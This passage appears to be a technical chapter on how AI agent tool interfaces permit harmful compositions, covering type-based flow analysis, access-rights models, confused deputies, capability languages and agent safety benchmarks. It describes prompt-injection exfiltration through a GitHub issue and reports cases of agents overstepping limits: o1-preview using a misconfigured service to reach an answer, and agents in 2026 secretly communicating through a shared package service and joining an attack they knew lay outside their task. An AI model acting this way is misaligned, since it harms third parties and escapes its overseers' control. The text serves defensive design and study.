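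If all five functions accepted and returned plain strings, any call could use the result of any other, and there would be 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 chains of three calls. Many would be useless, such as one that posts a message, searches for a file that matches the receipt and summarises the file's name. The types permit only nine of these chains. Only `read_file` accepts what `find_file` returns, and no function accepts an `Address` or a `Receipt`. With strings there are nearly ten million chains of ten calls, but with these types there are still nine, because a program can only lengthen a chain by summarising again.

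A designer can read through nine chains. Three of them end in `post`, and one of those, `find_file` → `read_file` → `post`, publishes a private file. The types rule out meaningless chains but still allow this leak, because a confidential memo and a press release are both `Text`.

The designer can separate them by splitting `Text` into two types:

```
read_file         FileRef     → PrivateText
summarise         PrivateText → PrivateText
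extract_address   PrivateText → Address
post              PublicText  → Receipt
```

Six chains of three calls remain, and no chain of any length leads from `read_file` to `post`. This also prevents the agent from publishing a summary of a file when the user asks for one. Nothing in the interface returns `PublicText` any more, so `post` works only on text that the program receives from elsewhere, such as an announcement the user has written.

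### Private data in an address

Users then ask the agent to follow the links in their files, so the designer adds `open_page`, which takes an `Address` and returns the page as `PublicText`. The table lists the calls that can use each function's result in the three versions of the interface:

| Result of | One `Text` type | Private and public text | With `open_page` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_file` | `read_file` | `read_file` | `read_file` |
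| `read_file` | `summarise`, `extract_address`, `post` | `summarise`, `extract_address` | `summarise`, `extract_address` |
| `summarise` | `summarise`, `extract_address`, `post` | `summarise`, `extract_address` | `summarise`, `extract_address` |
| `extract_address` | none | none | `open_page` |
| `open_page` | | | `post` |
| `post` | none | none | none |
| Chains of three calls | 9 | 6 | 9 |

There is now a route from `read_file` to `post` again, through `extract_address` and `open_page`. It leaks private data at `open_page`, one call before `post`, so removing `post` would not help. `extract_address` takes a web address from a private file, and to fetch the page, the agent's computer sends that address to the server that hosts it. Web addresses can contain customers' names, access codes or whole sentences. A designer may miss this leak because `post` publishes only a web page that was already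 public.

The signature of `open_page` makes it look as if it only brings information in. A type signature describes a function's inputs and outputs, but not what the function does in between. The designer therefore has to mark every function that sends something out, then check whether information from a private source can reach it, including data computed from private text. The designer could fix this case by having `extract_address` return a `PrivateAddress`, which `open_page` doesn't accept. But the agent could then no longer follow links from files, which `open_page` was added to allow.

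### The assumption about conversions

All these counts assume that a program can convert one type into another only by calling the primitives. In plain Python it can usually do so directly, for instance by writing `PublicText(str(memo))`. If programs can do this with every type, all 125 chains are possible again, so the designer needs some way to prevent these conversions.

The model can also move data from one type to the other. To post anything of its own, the agent needs programs that can create `PublicText` from words the model writes. But then one program can print a private memo, and the model can read it and write a second program that contains the same words as a new `PublicText`. Both programs obey the types. To prevent this, the designer has to stop programs from printing private text or stop the model from writing public text, and many office tasks require both abilities.

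### The same search in program synthesis

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of programs from a description of what they should do. Researchers in this field have long searched for calls that fit together into useful programs, and much the same search can show which compositions an interface permits. When every function takes one argument, the search needs only a plain graph in which each type is a point, each function is an arrow from its input type to its output type, and each path is a chain of calls. Prospector, an earlier tool, worked this way.

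A graph with arrows between types can't show that a function needs several arguments at once. Suppose the office agent also had `send`, which takes an `Address` and a `PublicText`. If the graph had an arrow from each of these to `Receipt`, there would be a path to `Receipt` from an address alone. Feng, Martins and colleagues (2017), in *Component-Based Synthesis for Complex APIs*, solve this with a Petri net, a diagram in which places hold tokens and transitions move them. Their tool, SyPet, makes a place for each type, a transition for each function and a token for each value the program has. The transition for `send` can fire only when the `Address` and `PublicText` places each hold a token, and firing replaces those tokens with one in `Receipt`. Since a program can use the same value twice, SyPet adds transitions that turn one token into two.

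In SyPet's main example, a programmer wants to rotate a shape around a point by a given angle, using a Java library with 725 methods. The programmer supplies the input and result types and a test case, and SyPet searches for a sequence of calls that leads from the input types to the result type. As *Directed Reachability for Infinite-State Systems* (2020) points out, tokens have no identity, so a path doesn't determine which of several values of the same type goes where. One method in the rotation program takes three numbers, and the net can't distinguish the angle from the coordinates. The memo and the press release had the same problem when both were `Text`. SyPet therefore leaves the arguments blank at first, then tries combinations of values of the right types until one passes the test.

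SyPet solved all 30 of the researchers' test tasks. The geometric mean time, which gives less weight to slow cases, was 2.33 seconds, but two tasks took nearly three minutes. For the rotation task, over 3.1 million programs with three calls have correct types. The office interface had nine chains because its types were few and specific, whereas a geometry library uses ordinary numbers for many different things. Many web services likewise describe most of their values as strings. In *Type-Directed Program Synthesis for RESTful APIs*, Guo and colleagues (2022) built a tool that infers more precise types for such services. A designer could use the same approach before mapping an existing interface.

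SyPet only accepts programs that use all their inputs and leave no result unused, because useful programs rarely waste values. A search for leaks has to drop this requirement, since a program that leaks data may waste any number of values. Dropping it also simplifies the search, because the designer only needs to find which types a program can ever obtain. The designer lists the types the program starts with, adds the result type of every function whose inputs are all on the list, and repeats this until no new types appear. Starting from a `Query`, the list grows to include `FileRef`, `PrivateText`, `Address`, `PublicText` and finally `Receipt`. Without `open_page`, the list stops at `Address`.

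This procedure always ends, because the list can't grow longer than the number of types. It also works for hundreds of functions. If the assumption about conversions holds, no program of any length can produce a type that never appears on the list.

The signatures may still leave out part of what a function does. For example, the Java method that takes three numbers returns nothing but changes an object the program already has. A designer tracing private data would need to know that the numbers are now inside that object. Feng and colleagues considered analysing each function's code to find out which arguments it changes, but judged this unrealistic for complex libraries. A designer who wrote all the functions can more easily determine which arguments each one changes.

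### When programs can hand out rights

None of the office primitives changes what anyone may do, but many real interfaces have functions that do, such as sharing a document, inviting a colleague or creating a folder with its own permissions. A program can use these functions to make a call possible that was impossible when the program started.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this with a table of rights. In one of their examples, Sam has created two files and given Joe some access to them:

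| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

The system's designer defines commands that change the table. A command can check whether certain rights are present and, if they are, add or delete rights or create new rows and columns. For example, one command lets the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that didn't contain it before. Some leaks are intended, so to get a useful answer Sam would first remove himself and anyone else he trusts from the table, then ask whether the others could spread the right further.

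Harrison and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every table and every set of commands. Their proof builds a computer out of the table. It uses a Turing machine, a minimal model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. In the table below, the tape contains W, X, Y and Z, and the machine is at the second cell in a state called q:

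| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | W | own | | |
| s2 | | X, q | own | |
| s3 | | | Y | own |
| s4 | | | | Z, end |

Each row stands for one cell of the tape. The letters on the diagonal are rights that a row has over itself, and `own` connects each cell to the next. Suppose the machine, in state q, must replace X with Y, move left and enter state p. The matching command checks that s1 owns s2 and that s2 has the rights X and q. It then deletes those two rights, gives s2 the right Y and gives s1 the right p. If the machine moves past the end of the tape, another command creates a row and column for a new cell.

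The machine's final state is also a right, and that right leaks exactly when the machine reaches the state. No algorithm can predict for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so no algorithm can predict every leak.

The proof needs commands that check and change several cells at once, and a table that can grow without limit. If each command performs only one operation, the question becomes decidable, but such systems are too limited to be of much use because a single command can't both create a file and record its owner. Tripunitara and Li later corrected an error in the original analysis of how hard this case is, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*.

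Without commands that create anything, the question is also decidable in principle, because the table can be filled in only a finite number of ways. But a table with four rows, four columns and three possible rights has 2⁴⁸ possible contents, or about 281 trillion. Harrison and colleagues proved that this version of the question is PSPACE-complete, which probably means that the time needed to answer it grows exponentially with the size of the table.

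They also warned against reading too much into their main result. It rules out a single method that works for all systems, but a designer may well be able to prove that a particular system is safe.

### Take and grant

Another response is to fix the commands in advance. Jones, Lipton and Snyder observed in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (1976) that simple protection primitives "may potentially interact in extremely complex ways". Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* describes the take-grant model as having four rules for changing rights. A program with the take right over something can acquire any right that thing has. A program with the grant right over something can give it any right the program has. A program can also create something new and hold any rights over it, and it can give up rights it holds.

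Even these rules can produce surprises. Suppose a company's table looks like this:

| | Agent | Backup program | Payroll file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | | | |
| Backup program | take | | read |

The agent has no rights at all. The backup program can take rights from the agent, but the agent can't take any from the backup program. The agent can nevertheless obtain the right to read the payroll file if the backup program cooperates, perhaps because someone has misled it:

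1. The agent creates a folder, with take and grant rights over it.
2. The backup program takes the grant right over the folder from the agent.
3. The backup program grants the folder the right to read the payroll file.
4. The agent takes that right from the folder.

Between two cooperating programs, either a take right or a grant right lets rights move in both directions. Any group of programs connected by these rights therefore forms a pool, in which each member can obtain any right that another member has. To determine whether a right can spread, an algorithm identifies the pools and looks for certain paths that connect them through files and other passive objects. The pools and paths depend only on the original table, so the algorithm can ignore everything that programs might create later. Its running time is proportional to the total number of programs, objects and rights in the table.

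Information can also reach the agent without any transfer of access rights. If the backup program reads the payroll file and copies it into a folder the agent can read, the agent learns the salaries without ever gaining the right to read the original file. Bishop traces such flows with a separate set of rules, and considers the flows in many ways more important than transfers of rights. A designer who checks only who may call `read_file` would miss these flows.

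### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Some security properties can hold for each part of a system but fail when the parts are connected. One is generalized noninterference, which McCullough (1987) introduced in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property*. Roughly, a system has this property if a public observer can't rule out any secret inputs from what they see.

*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving* (McLean, 1994) analyses McCullough's example of how the property can be lost. Two programs handle confidential requests, and each eventually answers every request it receives. When a cancellation arrives, a program that has answered all its requests may either announce that there is nothing to cancel or stay silent. An observer learns from the announcement only that no request is waiting, which could be true after any number of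 requests, and learns nothing from silence.

Now suppose someone connects the programs so that each one's answers become requests to the other, and a cancellation goes to both. A confidential request will circulate forever, because each program's answer is a new request to the other. If messages travel instantly, one of the programs then always has something to cancel. An observer who reads the announcement from both programs can therefore conclude that no confidential request has come in, which neither program reveals by itself.

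McLean traces the problem to feedback. If information passes in only one direction between the two programs, the combined system keeps the property. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, also proved that noninterference is preserved without feedback, and gave a method for preserving it when there is feedback. Other properties survive feedback because they are stricter. McLean proposes one called separability, but it suits only systems in which public events never affect secret ones. It would not suit an office agent that reads a web page before deciding which private file to open.

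A code-writing agent has feedback because the model reads each program's output before writing the next one. A designer who has checked every primitive separately therefore can't assume that the whole agent has the same properties. Some problems of this kind are still easy to check. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) gives an algorithm for checking whether someone can pass data improperly through a network of individually approved computers, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of computers and connections.

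### Loops, state and shared storage

Loops barely complicate the search for forbidden flows, because whether the types allow a path from private text to `post` doesn't depend on how often a program repeats it. But the types don't limit repetition, so they can't rule out the loop that floods the greenhouse bed.

State makes the order of calls matter. Adding fertiliser is safe after watering and harmful before it, although the types are the same in either order. Checking every possible state is impractical, since even 20 beds with ten moisture levels each have 10²⁰ combinations.

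Shared storage lets data move between calls that pass no values to each other. Suppose the office agent gets `save_note`, which stores a `PrivateText` under a name, and `load_note`, which takes a name and returns a `PublicText`. A program can save a memo, load it and post it, but no arrow in the type graph connects saving to loading. The designer can add the store to the graph, with an arrow from `save_note` and another to `load_note`. The search will then find the leak, but it will also flag a program that saves and posts a lunch menu. Avoiding such false alarms requires knowing what the store contains at each moment, and no algorithm can work that out in every case for programs with unrestricted loops and storage.

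| Question | Small typed interface | With loops, state and shared storage |
|---|---|---|
| Can private data reach a function that sends it out? | yes or no, by searching the graph | "no" is reliable if the graph includes every store and every such function, but "yes" may be a false alarm |
| Which chains of three calls fit together? | the designer can list them | the list omits calls that affect each other through state or storage |
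| How often can a program make a call? | the types don't show this | the same, unless the function enforces a limit |
| Can a program gain a right it lacks? | no, if no function changes rights | easy to answer under the take-grant rules, but undecidable for arbitrary commands |
| Is a permitted chain harmful? | the designer has to judge | the designer has to judge, and the answer may depend on the state |

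The search can also miss compositions if the graph leaves out a store. A log file that one program writes and another reads is a store, and so is a mailbox that several agents can open, even if the designer never thought of them as part of the interface.

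## Harmful compositions that designers did not foresee

Designers can search an interface for harmful compositions only if they know what the interface connects. In most of the published cases below, the harm came through a connection that nobody had considered: data passing between two permitted calls, a program using its own authority on someone else's behalf, a service that was reachable by mistake, or storage shared by parts that were supposed to be separate. A call that is harmless once may also do damage when repeated a thousand times.

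### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

GitHub's MCP server lets an agent read issues, open the user's private repositories and propose changes to code. Anyone can file an issue on a public repository. In 2025, researchers found that an attacker could put instructions in an issue and get the agent to copy private material into a public pull request, using only calls the agent was allowed to make.

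*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) uses this case to illustrate a general rule that an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can control, and has a way to send data out. Prompt injection works on such an agent because models can't reliably distinguish instructions by their source. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which people had found this weakness since 2023.

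Removing any one of the three prevents the data theft. An agent without private data has nothing to leak. If it reads no untrusted text, the attacker can't give it instructions, and if it can't send anything out, it can't leak data even when it obeys them. Willison considers the outward channel generally the easiest to remove, but a designer has to find every such channel first. Data can leave when the agent loads an image, shows the user a link to click, or calls a function like `open_page` that seems only to fetch things. Willison also rejects filters that catch 95% or 99% of attacks, because an attacker can keep rephrasing the instructions until they get through.

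Breaking this path prevents theft but not other damage. An agent that can delete files may still do so after reading a malicious email, without sending anything. Meta's Agents Rule of Two therefore widens the third property to cover changing state as well as communicating externally, and allows an agent at most two of the three properties in a session. Persistent storage can defeat this limit. Suppose one session saves text from a malicious web page as a note, and a later session that has private data and can communicate externally loads the note. The later session then has all three properties, although its designer believed it read nothing untrusted.

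### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Its compiler could write debugging information to any file the user named. The company also wanted the compiler to record which language features people used, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in the compiler's own directory, which also held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging information, the compiler overwrote the bills.

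The compiler acted with authority from two sources, the user and its own licence. It should have opened the debugging file using only the user's authority, but it had no way to specify this in its request. The operating system allowed the request because the licence covered the directory.

Hardy points out that the code was correct when it was written, and became wrong when the company added the licence. To foresee the problem, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Making the compiler reject the billing file's name wouldn't have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files and might gain more. Rejecting the whole directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. In Hardy's solution,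 the user gives the compiler a capability to the output file instead of a name. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later gave the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks in a programming language, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They also related it to information-flow integrity, which concerns keeping untrusted data from influencing trusted data.

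Any primitive can be a confused deputy, because the designer's code often runs with more authority than the agent's program. Suppose the greenhouse's `write_log` function accepts a file name and runs under the designer's account. A sandboxed agent could then overwrite the valve controller's settings by passing the name of the settings file to `write_log`.

### Unexpected reach and shared storage

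OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reports that an early version of o1-preview was attempting a security exercise, but the machine it was supposed to break into had failed to start. A misconfiguration let the model reach the service that managed such machines, and it used that service to get the answer. OpenAI said its infrastructure didn't rely on the misconfigured barrier and stayed secure. It described the behaviour as benign, but also as an example of a model gathering more resources when its goal proved impossible. The resets that Factorio agents triggered without a documented method may be a milder case.

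Even experts who try to block easy solutions can miss some. o1-preview and o1-mini solved only 2.5% and 3.9% of a set of professional-level exercises from hacking competitions, and most of their solutions were shortcuts that the organisers had not foreseen. One exercise was meant to require an advanced Python technique, but a simple one was enough.

A much larger case in July 2026 involved shared storage. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on security tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they all installed software through the same internal service, which wasn't designed to keep its users apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that about 1,200 agents had used this service as a message board. About 700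 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test would score them. METR adds that the agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone.

An agent could leave a message for another agent using only its permission to install packages. A designer listing what each agent could do would have written "install packages" and probably wouldn't have recorded a communication path between agents. METR's staff spent six days at OpenAI, lacked records of some of the activity, and used AI agents that they describe as often unreliable for much of the analysis. The exact numbers are therefore uncertain, but the existence of the shared channel is well established.

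### Harmless calls, repeated

Documented harm from repetition alone is harder to find. The nearest example is Anthropic's unlimited Slack-checking loop. One copy is harmless, but a thousand forgotten copies, each checking every five seconds, would send 200 requests a second. Nobody has reported damage from this program, and the greenhouse flood is also hypothetical.

Repetition also makes rare failures likely. If a call goes wrong with probability r, and the calls are independent, the probability that at least one of N calls goes wrong is

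```
1 − (1 − r)^N
```

If a call fails once in a thousand times, a loop of a thousand calls has a 63% chance of at least one failure. A designer who tried the call 20 times would probably never have seen it fail.

### With and without an attacker

Each of these causes can do harm whether or not anyone is attacking the agent:

| Cause | With an attacker | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Data path | an email tells the agent to publish a private file | the agent mistakes a confidential memo for a press release and publishes it |
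| Confused deputy | a document tells the agent to save its log under the name of the settings file | the agent happens to choose that name |
| Unexpected reach | a web page tells the agent to command the valve controller directly | the agent does so because `open_valve` keeps failing |
| Shared storage | someone plants instructions in a note that another agent will load | one agent saves an unfinished plan and another carries it out |
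| Repetition | a message tells the agent to answer every email, including automatic replies | a retry loop pays the same invoice several times |

The last column includes two different problems. An agent that publishes the memo has made a mistake, and better labels on the files might prevent it. An agent that commands the valve controller directly is pursuing its assigned goal in a way its designer didn't want. Clearer instructions may do less to prevent the second problem. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

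Keeping untrusted text away from an agent blocks the attacks in the table, but it doesn't stop the agent from causing harm by mistake or in pursuit of a goal. A harmful path that an agent would rarely take by mistake still matters, because an attacker will search for it, and so may an agent that has failed at its task by every permitted route.

### Skills that pass inspection one at a time

Public registries now offer thousands of skills for agents. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when it seems relevant to a task. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a benchmark built from two registries, contains 139 plainly malicious skills and 124 that are dangerous only in certain situations. Registries and scanners usually check each skill separately, and two studies from June 2026 examined what these checks miss.

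Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, ran agents in simulated environments and counted a harmful outcome only when it happened there, not when the model merely described it. The average rates across models were:

| Test | Models | Baseline | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill finds a target and another acts on it | 9 | 0% with the first skill alone, 1.4% with the second | 33.6% |
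| One skill vouches for a harmful skill, which the agent may then install | 5 | 1.1% | 83.9% |
| One skill gives advice before the agent decides on a risky request | 10 | 15.7% | 34.0% |

In the first test, a trial counts as harmful only if one skill finds a target and the other changes that same target. An agent with just one of the skills can hardly meet this definition, so we learn little from the near-zero baselines and more from the differences between models. With both skills and a neutrally worded task, DeepSeek-V4 caused the harmful change in 91.5% of trials, GPT-5.5 in 48.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 in none.

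In the second test, Claude Opus 4.5 never installed the harmful skill without the reviewing skill's endorsement, and installed it in all 401 trials with the endorsement. Calling the reviewing skill benign is generous, since it endorses something harmful, but the result still shows designers that agents readily trust another component's endorsement.

The third test gives the weakest support for the paper's conclusion. An ordinary description of the task, with no advice from another skill, raised risky approvals from 15.7% to 27.0%, so most of the increase didn't come from combining skills. On the 52 cases that met a stricter standard, agents approved 35.1% of risky requests with the task description but only 18.4% when another skill supplied plain findings, close to the 14.6% they approved with unrelated text. Stronger advice that sounded like authorisation raised the rate to 39.6%.

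*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines how common risky pairs of skills are in a real registry. Its system, SkillReact, searches the text and code of each skill for signs of eight abilities, such as reading files, making network connections and starting programs. It forbids ten combinations of these abilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network, which together could leak private files. Of 1,520 skills from the ClawHub registry, 651 contained no forbidden combination on their own. These 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and SkillReact flagged 47,075 of them (22.25%) because the two skills together had a forbidden combination.

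Most of the flags were false alarms. The search matches words as well as code, so a sentence such as "no API keys needed" can count as a sign that a skill uses credentials. On 50 skills, the search's labels for reading files agreed with a language model's labels barely more often than chance. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues took 20 examples of each forbidden combination. Two language models assessed all 200, then a person made the final judgment. The person accepted 39 as real risks, or 18.2% after weighting by how common each combination was (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%).

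That 18.2% is a share of the flagged combinations, and a pair can have several. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 4% of all pairs, or some 8,600, are truly risky, if each pair's flags are either all right or all wrong. The upper limit from their sample is 6.8%, though that figure has the same sampling error. Only one person judged the examples, after seeing the models' verdicts. Nobody checked the pairs that SkillReact didn't flag, so the study can't show how many risky ones it missed.

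The researchers confirmed very little of this by running agents. They tested 13 pairs, all including the same popular skill, and directly asked the agent to download and run a program. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued at least the download command in all 39 trials, and the command to run the program in 36. On three of these pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time, while Claude Opus 4.7 usually issued the download command but never the command to run the program. The tests recorded what the models tried to do, not whether it worked.

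A control experiment suggests that the skills weren't the cause. Six other models received the same request, and the researchers checked whether their written answers complied. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair of skills, and 11 of 18 with the supposedly dangerous pair. The agents in the Claude tests also had a shell tool, so they could have downloaded and run a program without either skill. Checking pairs of skills makes sense only where the skills determine what an agent can do, and an agent with a shell and an open network connection already has most of the forbidden combinations.

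The two studies support checking skills together, but neither shows how often an installed pair causes harm in ordinary use. Xie and colleagues built their own cases, and Wang and colleagues mostly counted elements that could combine to cause harm.

### How tests look for harm

To test an agent safely, a designer needs an environment where harmful actions have no real effect, and a way to tell when one has occurred. ToolEmu, a 2024 system, uses a language model to simulate tools by generating plausible results from their descriptions, so a designer can test dangerous tools without running or even building them. But an emulator that works from descriptions covers only documented behavior. It probably would not simulate the misconfigured service that o1-preview found, or let separate agents discover each other through a package service.

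In AppWorld, another benchmark from 2024, agents write programs to operate working simulations of everyday applications. When the agent finishes, the test compares the final contents of the applications' databases with the starting contents to check that the required changes took place and nothing else changed. An agent asked to pay a friend fails if it also deletes a contact. The test's author doesn't have to anticipate that deletion, so this kind of check is well suited to unforeseen compositions. But it requires a list of acceptable changes for every task, and it can miss harm that leaves the databases unchanged, such as a private file reaching the wrong person through a web request.

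Newer systems generate test cases automatically. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one called VERA, which combines kinds of harm, methods of attack and working environments collected from research papers. Each case has a specific harm, a starting state and a program that checks whether the harm occurred. The program uses the final state and the record of tool calls rather than the agent's claim that it refused or succeeded. The published set has 1,600 cases.

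VERA prepares three versions of each scenario. The first has no attacker, the second lets an attacker write the user's messages, and the third also lets the attacker alter what the tools return. Harm in the first version would point to the agent's own mistake or its pursuit of the goal. In the third, average attack success rates reached 93.9%. This is a severe test, since someone who only plants text on a web page doesn't control the user's messages.

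VERA looks for named harms, and a new kind enters its catalogue only after at least five papers or attack scenarios support it. It can therefore find new combinations of known problems, but it would probably miss a problem that nobody has described. AppWorld's comparison of states can catch such a problem if the problem changes the database. A designer could use both, with VERA's cases to elicit harmful behavior and AppWorld's check to detect unexpected database changes.

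When a test finds harm, a further run can show which part of the interface contributed. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, a 2026 study of failures caused by skills, compares pairs of runs that have the same task, model, files and checking program but different available skills. A designer could similarly remove one primitive at a time and repeat the test.

### A test run that finds nothing

Xie and colleagues divide the risk of a path into the probability that the agent takes it and the probability that taking it does harm. An agent that never takes a harmful path in a test may still be able to, and a small change in the situation can make it likely to do so. In their second test, Claude Opus 4.5 went from a perfect record to complete failure when one endorsement was added.

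The number of trials also limits the conclusion. Claude Opus 4.5 caused no harm in 750 neutrally worded trials of the first test. If those trials were independent, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 0.4%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an office that ran 1,000 similar tasks a day would expect four harmful outcomes daily. The trials were five attempts at each of 150 cases, so the uncertainty is somewhat larger.

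A test that finds no harm also covers only the model and permissions tested. DeepSeek-V4 usually caused harm with the same skills that Opus 4.5 used safely. Designers therefore have to test again when they change the model or the permissions, even if the code stays the same. For example, Hardy's compiler could have passed every test of its debugging output before it received its licence.

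## Making unwanted compositions impossible to write

A program can't use an object it has no way to obtain, even if tests fail to reveal that the program is harmful. *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1965) applied this idea to computers shared by many people. In its design, each running computation has a list of capabilities. Each entry points to one object, such as a block of memory, and specifies whether the computation may read it, write to it or run it as code. A program refers to an entry by its position in the list. The operating system maintains the list, so a program can't gain access to anything new by making up a position number.

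The object-capability model applies the same principle within a programming language. A reference, the value through which code uses an object, is also the permission to use it. In Miller's account, code can get a reference to an existing object in only three ways: it had the reference when the system started, received it when the code was created, or got it from other code that held it. Code also gets a reference to anything it creates. The designer's software starts the agent's program, so what the program can affect depends on the objects the designer hands over and on what those objects return.

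### From a file system to one log

Suppose the greenhouse agent has to record each watering. The designer could give its program a `files` object that can read, write and delete any file by name. A narrower object would be enough:

```python
class WateringLog:
    def __init__(self, file):
        self._file = file
    def append(self, line: str) -> None:
        self._file.write(line + "\n")

log = WateringLog(open("watering.log", "a"))
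run(program, {"log": log, "tomatoes": tomato_bed})
```

The designer's code opens the file, where `"a"` means that new text goes at the end. It then runs the agent's program with two objects, the log and the tomato bed. If the language enforces the object-capability rules, the choice of object determines what the program can do:

| Action | With `files` | With `log` |
|---|---|---|
| record a watering | yes | yes |
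| read the valve controller's password | yes | no |
| erase yesterday's entries | yes | no |
| fill the disk with a million lines | yes | yes |
| leave a message for an agent that reads the log | yes | yes |

`append` doesn't accept a file name, so it can't become a confused deputy that overwrites the settings file. The designer could prevent the last two actions by limiting the number of entries and replacing the free text with fixed fields, such as a bed and a number of seconds.

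Critics have objected that a capability can't be taken back once it is granted, a claim Miller and colleagues call a myth. The usual solution is to give the program a caretaker, an object that forwards calls to the real object until the designer switches the caretaker off. After that, the program still holds the caretaker but can't use it to reach the real object.

A caretaker fails if the real object returns something too powerful. If `tomatoes` had a method that returned the object for the whole greenhouse, the caretaker would pass that object to the program, which could keep using it after the designer switched the caretaker off. Miller's solution is a membrane, which puts a new caretaker around every object that passes through it in either direction. It doesn't wrap plain data such as text and numbers, because nobody can take back information that a program has already read.

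### Global functions, reflection and casts

In ordinary Python, the agent's program can ignore `log` and call `open` on any file. Miller calls a name like `open` a magic name because it gives code authority that nobody handed to it. The program can also use reflection, the features for inspecting a running program, to find the file object inside `log`.

Some languages let programs forge references. In C++, for example, a program can cast any integer to a memory address, which tells the compiler to treat the integer as a pointer. Java prevents this, but Miller still excludes Java from the object-capability languages because some of its built-in classes provide authority whether or not the designer wants them to, and because two Java objects with no reference to each other can communicate through a global variable.

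A restricted language removes these routes. Joe-E, for example, is a version of Java in which global variables must be constants that hold only unchangeable data. A sandbox instead blocks the program's access to files, other programs and the network, without changing the language. It is easier to adopt because the agent can write ordinary code. However, it usually applies the same limits to the whole program, while a restricted language can give different parts of a program different objects.

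### Cloudflare's bindings

Cloudflare's Code Mode, which turns MCP tools into typed functions, combines a sandbox with supplied objects. According to Varda and Pai, it runs each program in a new isolate, a separate JavaScript runtime, and discards the isolate afterwards. An isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory. Inside it, JavaScript's usual network functions only produce errors.

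The program reaches the outside world through bindings, live objects that represent the connected MCP servers. When the program calls a function on a binding, the call goes to supervising software, which adds the access key and forwards the request. The key never enters the sandbox, so the program can't leak it. Varda and Pai prefer this to filtering network traffic, because a supervisor often can't distinguish legitimate requests from others and a model can't easily predict which ones a filter will block.

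But a binding includes everything its server offers. In Varda and Pai's own example, a server for searching documentation also has a function called `fetch_generic_url_content`, which fetches any web address. The sandbox has no internet access, but the server does, so a program that also had private data could leak it by putting it in the address, as with the office agent's `open_page`. To prevent this, a designer has to supply a narrower object with only the search functions.

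### Capture sets

Giving the agent fewer objects doesn't help when its task requires two operations that are harmful in combination. Suppose the agent must read private files and also send text to a model in the cloud. A sandbox has to permit both, and the leak occurs when the program passes data from the files to the model.

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, present a system called TACIT that can reject such a program before it runs. The agent writes its programs in Scala 3, using an experimental feature that tracks capabilities in types. For example:

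```scala
val f = fs.access("OUTPUT.md")
val save = (s: String) => f.write(s)
```

The first line obtains a file from the file-system object `fs`. The second defines a function that writes text to the file. The compiler gives `save` this type:

```
String ->{f} Unit
```

The function takes a `String` and returns `Unit`, meaning it has no useful result. The braces contain its capture set, which is the set of capabilities it may use. Here that is only `f`. The compiler infers the capture set from the function's code, so the agent rarely has to write it. A function with an empty capture set is pure and has a plain arrow, as in `String -> String`. It can compute a result, but it can't write to a file, send a message or change anything outside itself.

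Capture sets also limit how long a program can keep a capability. `requestFileSystem("/data") { ... }` supplies a file-system object to the code inside the braces. If that code returns a function that would use the object later, the function's type includes the object in its capture set, and the compiler rejects the program. A caretaker would stop the same function only when the program called it.

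### Why `map` accepts only pure functions

TACIT returns the contents of protected files in a container called `Classified`. The main part of its definition is short:

```scala
trait Classified[+T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

`T` is the type of the hidden content, such as `String`. The `map` method applies a function to the content and puts the result in a new container. If `map` accepted any function, a program could pass it one that sends the content to a website, so the plain arrow in `T -> U` requires a pure function. The result must also stay in a container, because a pure function can return its input unchanged.

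This is more flexible than the office agent's split between private and public text, where the agent could use only the functions the designer had written for private text. Here the agent can write its own functions, for instance to count words or remove names.

Some work on private text needs a language model, so TACIT has a `chat` function that sends classified text to a separate, trusted model and returns the answer in another container.

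### An accepted program and a rejected one

This program from the paper summarises a confidential contract:

```scala
val summary = requestFileSystem("/data") {
  val doc = readClassified("secret/contract.txt")
  chat("Summarize:", doc)
}
println(summary)
```

The compiler accepts each step:

1. `requestFileSystem` supplies the file-system capability inside the braces.
2. `readClassified` uses it and returns a `Classified[String]`.
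3. Since `doc` is classified, the compiler chooses the version of `chat` that returns a `Classified[String]`.
4. That value has an empty capture set, so it can leave the braces and become `summary`.
5. `println` writes to two places. The agent reads `Classified(****)`, while the user reads the actual summary in a separate window that the agent can't see.

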